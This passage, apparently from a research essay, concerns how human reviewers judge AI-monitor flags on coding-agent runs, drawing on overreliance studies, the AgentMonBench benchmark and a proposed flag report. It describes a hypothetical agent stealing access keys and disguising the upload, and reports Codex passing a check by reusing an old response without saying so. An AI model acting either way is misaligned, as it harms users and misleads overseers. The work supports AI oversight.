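Many studies measure whether people trust or like an explanation, which is weak evidence of whether it is correct. The same survey describes LogPrompt, a system that looks for anomalies in computer logs. Six experts rated its explanations between 4.2 and 4.5 out of 5, but its F1 score for detecting anomalies as they happened was at most 0.45.

A better method is to record people's decisions before and after they see the system's advice, as in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), which concerns attacks on drones. Two numbers then matter:

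- when a person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, how often they switched;
- when a person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong, how often they kept their answer.

Overreliance lowers the second number. Suppose a reviewer judges the coding run innocent, then reads "possible credential theft" and escalates it. The change is a correction if the agent stole the keys and overreliance if it didn't. A trust questionnaire would give the same result in both cases.

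Overreliance can also go unnoticed in overall accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) found accuracy of 66% to 67% both with and without explanations. But in its preliminary results, people seemed to correct fewer of the system's mistakes when they were also shown predicted outcomes.

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) studied factory inspection and found that the AI improved performance when it was right, but either worsened it or had no effect when it was wrong. The paper found little sign that people accepted the AI's output blindly. This may be because the AI was unreliable enough to keep them careful.

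Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make the AI's mistakes easy to see. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) used a maze task in which the AI was right 80% of the time and its explanation was the path it had taken. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, which a participant could spot without solving the maze.

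Most explanations of flags are hard for a reviewer to check. "Credential reads contributed 12.5 points" looks the same whether or not the agent did anything wrong. A claim that the agent uploaded access keys can be much easier to check, provided the uploaded file is shown next to it. If the file contains only sample data, the reviewer can see that the claim is wrong.

Adding a person to an AI system doesn't guarantee better decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination can still do better than the person alone. Monitoring teams should therefore compare the decisions of reviewers who have explanations with those of reviewers who don't, and with the monitor's own.

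### How far the evidence carries over

The fraud experiments are the best evidence on how useful lists of feature shares are, because the analysts were trained and the alerts were real, with mostly false positives. But an analyst can inspect a whole payment in about a minute, so an explanation saves little searching. A pointer to step 305 of a 400-step run could save much more, so the fraud results may underestimate its value.

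The studies of agents' work probably overestimate how well reviewers would catch misconduct. At least a third of the answers in the controlled experiments were wrong, so participants had more reason to expect a problem than reviewers would in a queue where 99% of flags are false. The participants also judged honest mistakes, whereas an agent that stole keys might try to make the upload look routine.

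Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy in both groups of studies, so this finding is the most likely to carry over. It is much less certain that specific, checkable claims lead to better decisions. That idea fits the 25 cases in which participants checked the wrong thing, and the maze, where errors were visible, but nobody seems to have tested it on flagged runs.

### Choosing what to verify

If reviewers can check only a few things, something has to choose them. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, ask monitors to find consequential decisions that a user should verify, along with the evidence for each. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each:

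- In SpecGAP, the researchers delete requirements from a task's instructions, and the monitor has to find code whose behavior the instructions no longer specify.
- In SilentSwap, they change the code so that it departs from the instructions but still passes its tests.
- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only what came before the objection and has to identify the decision that prompted it.

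They also propose a way to organize a run before the monitor reads it. Software first splits the record into pieces of evidence, each with a pointer to its source. It then links what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent reported back, and groups these links by task. This stage uses no language model, so the grouping can't introduce invented evidence. A language-model monitor then reads the result, which they call an evidence-grounded behavior graph, and decides what the user should check.

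The table shows how well monitors located the right evidence, averaged over eight models. All scores run from 0 to 1, but the three parts use different measures.

| Part | Original material | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| SilentSwap | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.51 | 0.56 |

FeedbackTrace is the closest to flag review. All eight models did better on it with the graph, but even the best found a relevant piece of evidence in only 61 of 100 sessions. This score doesn't penalize a monitor for also citing irrelevant evidence. The models were worse at describing the decision than at finding the evidence. Their descriptions scored an average of 0.47 for how well they matched the correct one.

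Three of the models did worse on longer records, finding relevant evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest third to 53%. At 200,000 tokens, the coding run would be nearly four times as long as the average session.

Sun and colleagues also added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one, a check of an online service had passed only because the agent reused an old response. Codex didn't disclose this on its own, but with the added review it told the user that nobody had verified the live connection. It also disclosed the main problem in the other four cases. Five selected cases can't show how often this would work, and none of the experiments measured whether people made better decisions.

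### A report for the coding run

For the 400-step run, these findings support a short report that gives the reviewer something definite to check. Most of the entries below are invented, but the scores match the results of the deletion test described earlier.

| Part | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent may have uploaded access keys at step 305. Removing this step lowers the score from 82 to 35. |
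| Log entries | The computer's log records that the agent opened a credentials file at step 212. The network log records an upload of 2 kilobytes at step 305, with the destination address. Each entry opens the original log. |
| Comparison runs | Agents open a credentials file in 1% of all coding runs and 40% of storage repairs. In 200 cleared storage repairs, 150 agents uploaded a test file, all to their project's own storage. |
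| Innocent reading | The agent uploaded a sample file to test the repaired connection. If so, the address belongs to the project and the file contains no keys. |
| Not checked | Who owns the address. Whether the file contains the keys in encoded form. A plain-text search found none. |
| Full record | A link to all 400 steps, which opens at step 305. |

The claim comes first because so many of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants checked the wrong thing. It uses "may have" because the monitor has no information about what was in the file. Step 212 is given as supporting evidence, not the main reason, because it had little effect on the score in the deletion test.

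The log entries come from the computer and the network, not from the agent. This avoids the problem with the green check marks, which could repeat the agent's false claims.

Comparison runs provide some of the context the fraud analysts asked for. In this case, they make the credentials file look less suspicious and shift attention to the destination.

The explanation includes an innocent reading because most flags are false. A list of the facts that would have to be true for that reading to hold is more useful than a reassuring story, which reviewers might accept because it sounds reasonable. Singh and colleagues' results give some support for showing evidence on both sides, although they didn't test that feature separately.

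A line listing what nobody has checked might limit the false confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found. One participant preferred the specification display because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other displays suggested unjustified confidence. But the later display also marked some requirements as unknown, and confidence still rose, so such a line may not be enough for a monitoring team.

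The link matters because participants felt lost when a summary was not connected to the agent's process. Reviewers also need it when the report identifies the wrong step. Feature shares and descriptions of the model's activations can go behind a second link for the people who maintain the monitor. They might slow the reviewer down on the main page, as the explanations did for the fraud analysts.

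With this report, the reviewer's first task is to find out who owns the address. If reviewers still can't settle a case, they need an option besides dismissing or escalating it, just as fraud analysts can pass a payment to a senior colleague.

A company could test the report by giving some reviewers only the score and the full record, some the report, and some a placebo report that cites randomly chosen steps. It should separately record review time, bad runs missed and clean runs escalated. If reviewers catch half the bad runs without the report and 70% with it, the company would need about 90 bad runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Real bad runs are far too rare, so it would have to plant them. At five planted runs a week, comparing the first two groups alone would take about 36 weeks. Having several reviewers read each run would shorten this somewhat, but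 extra readings of the same run add less information than readings of different runs.
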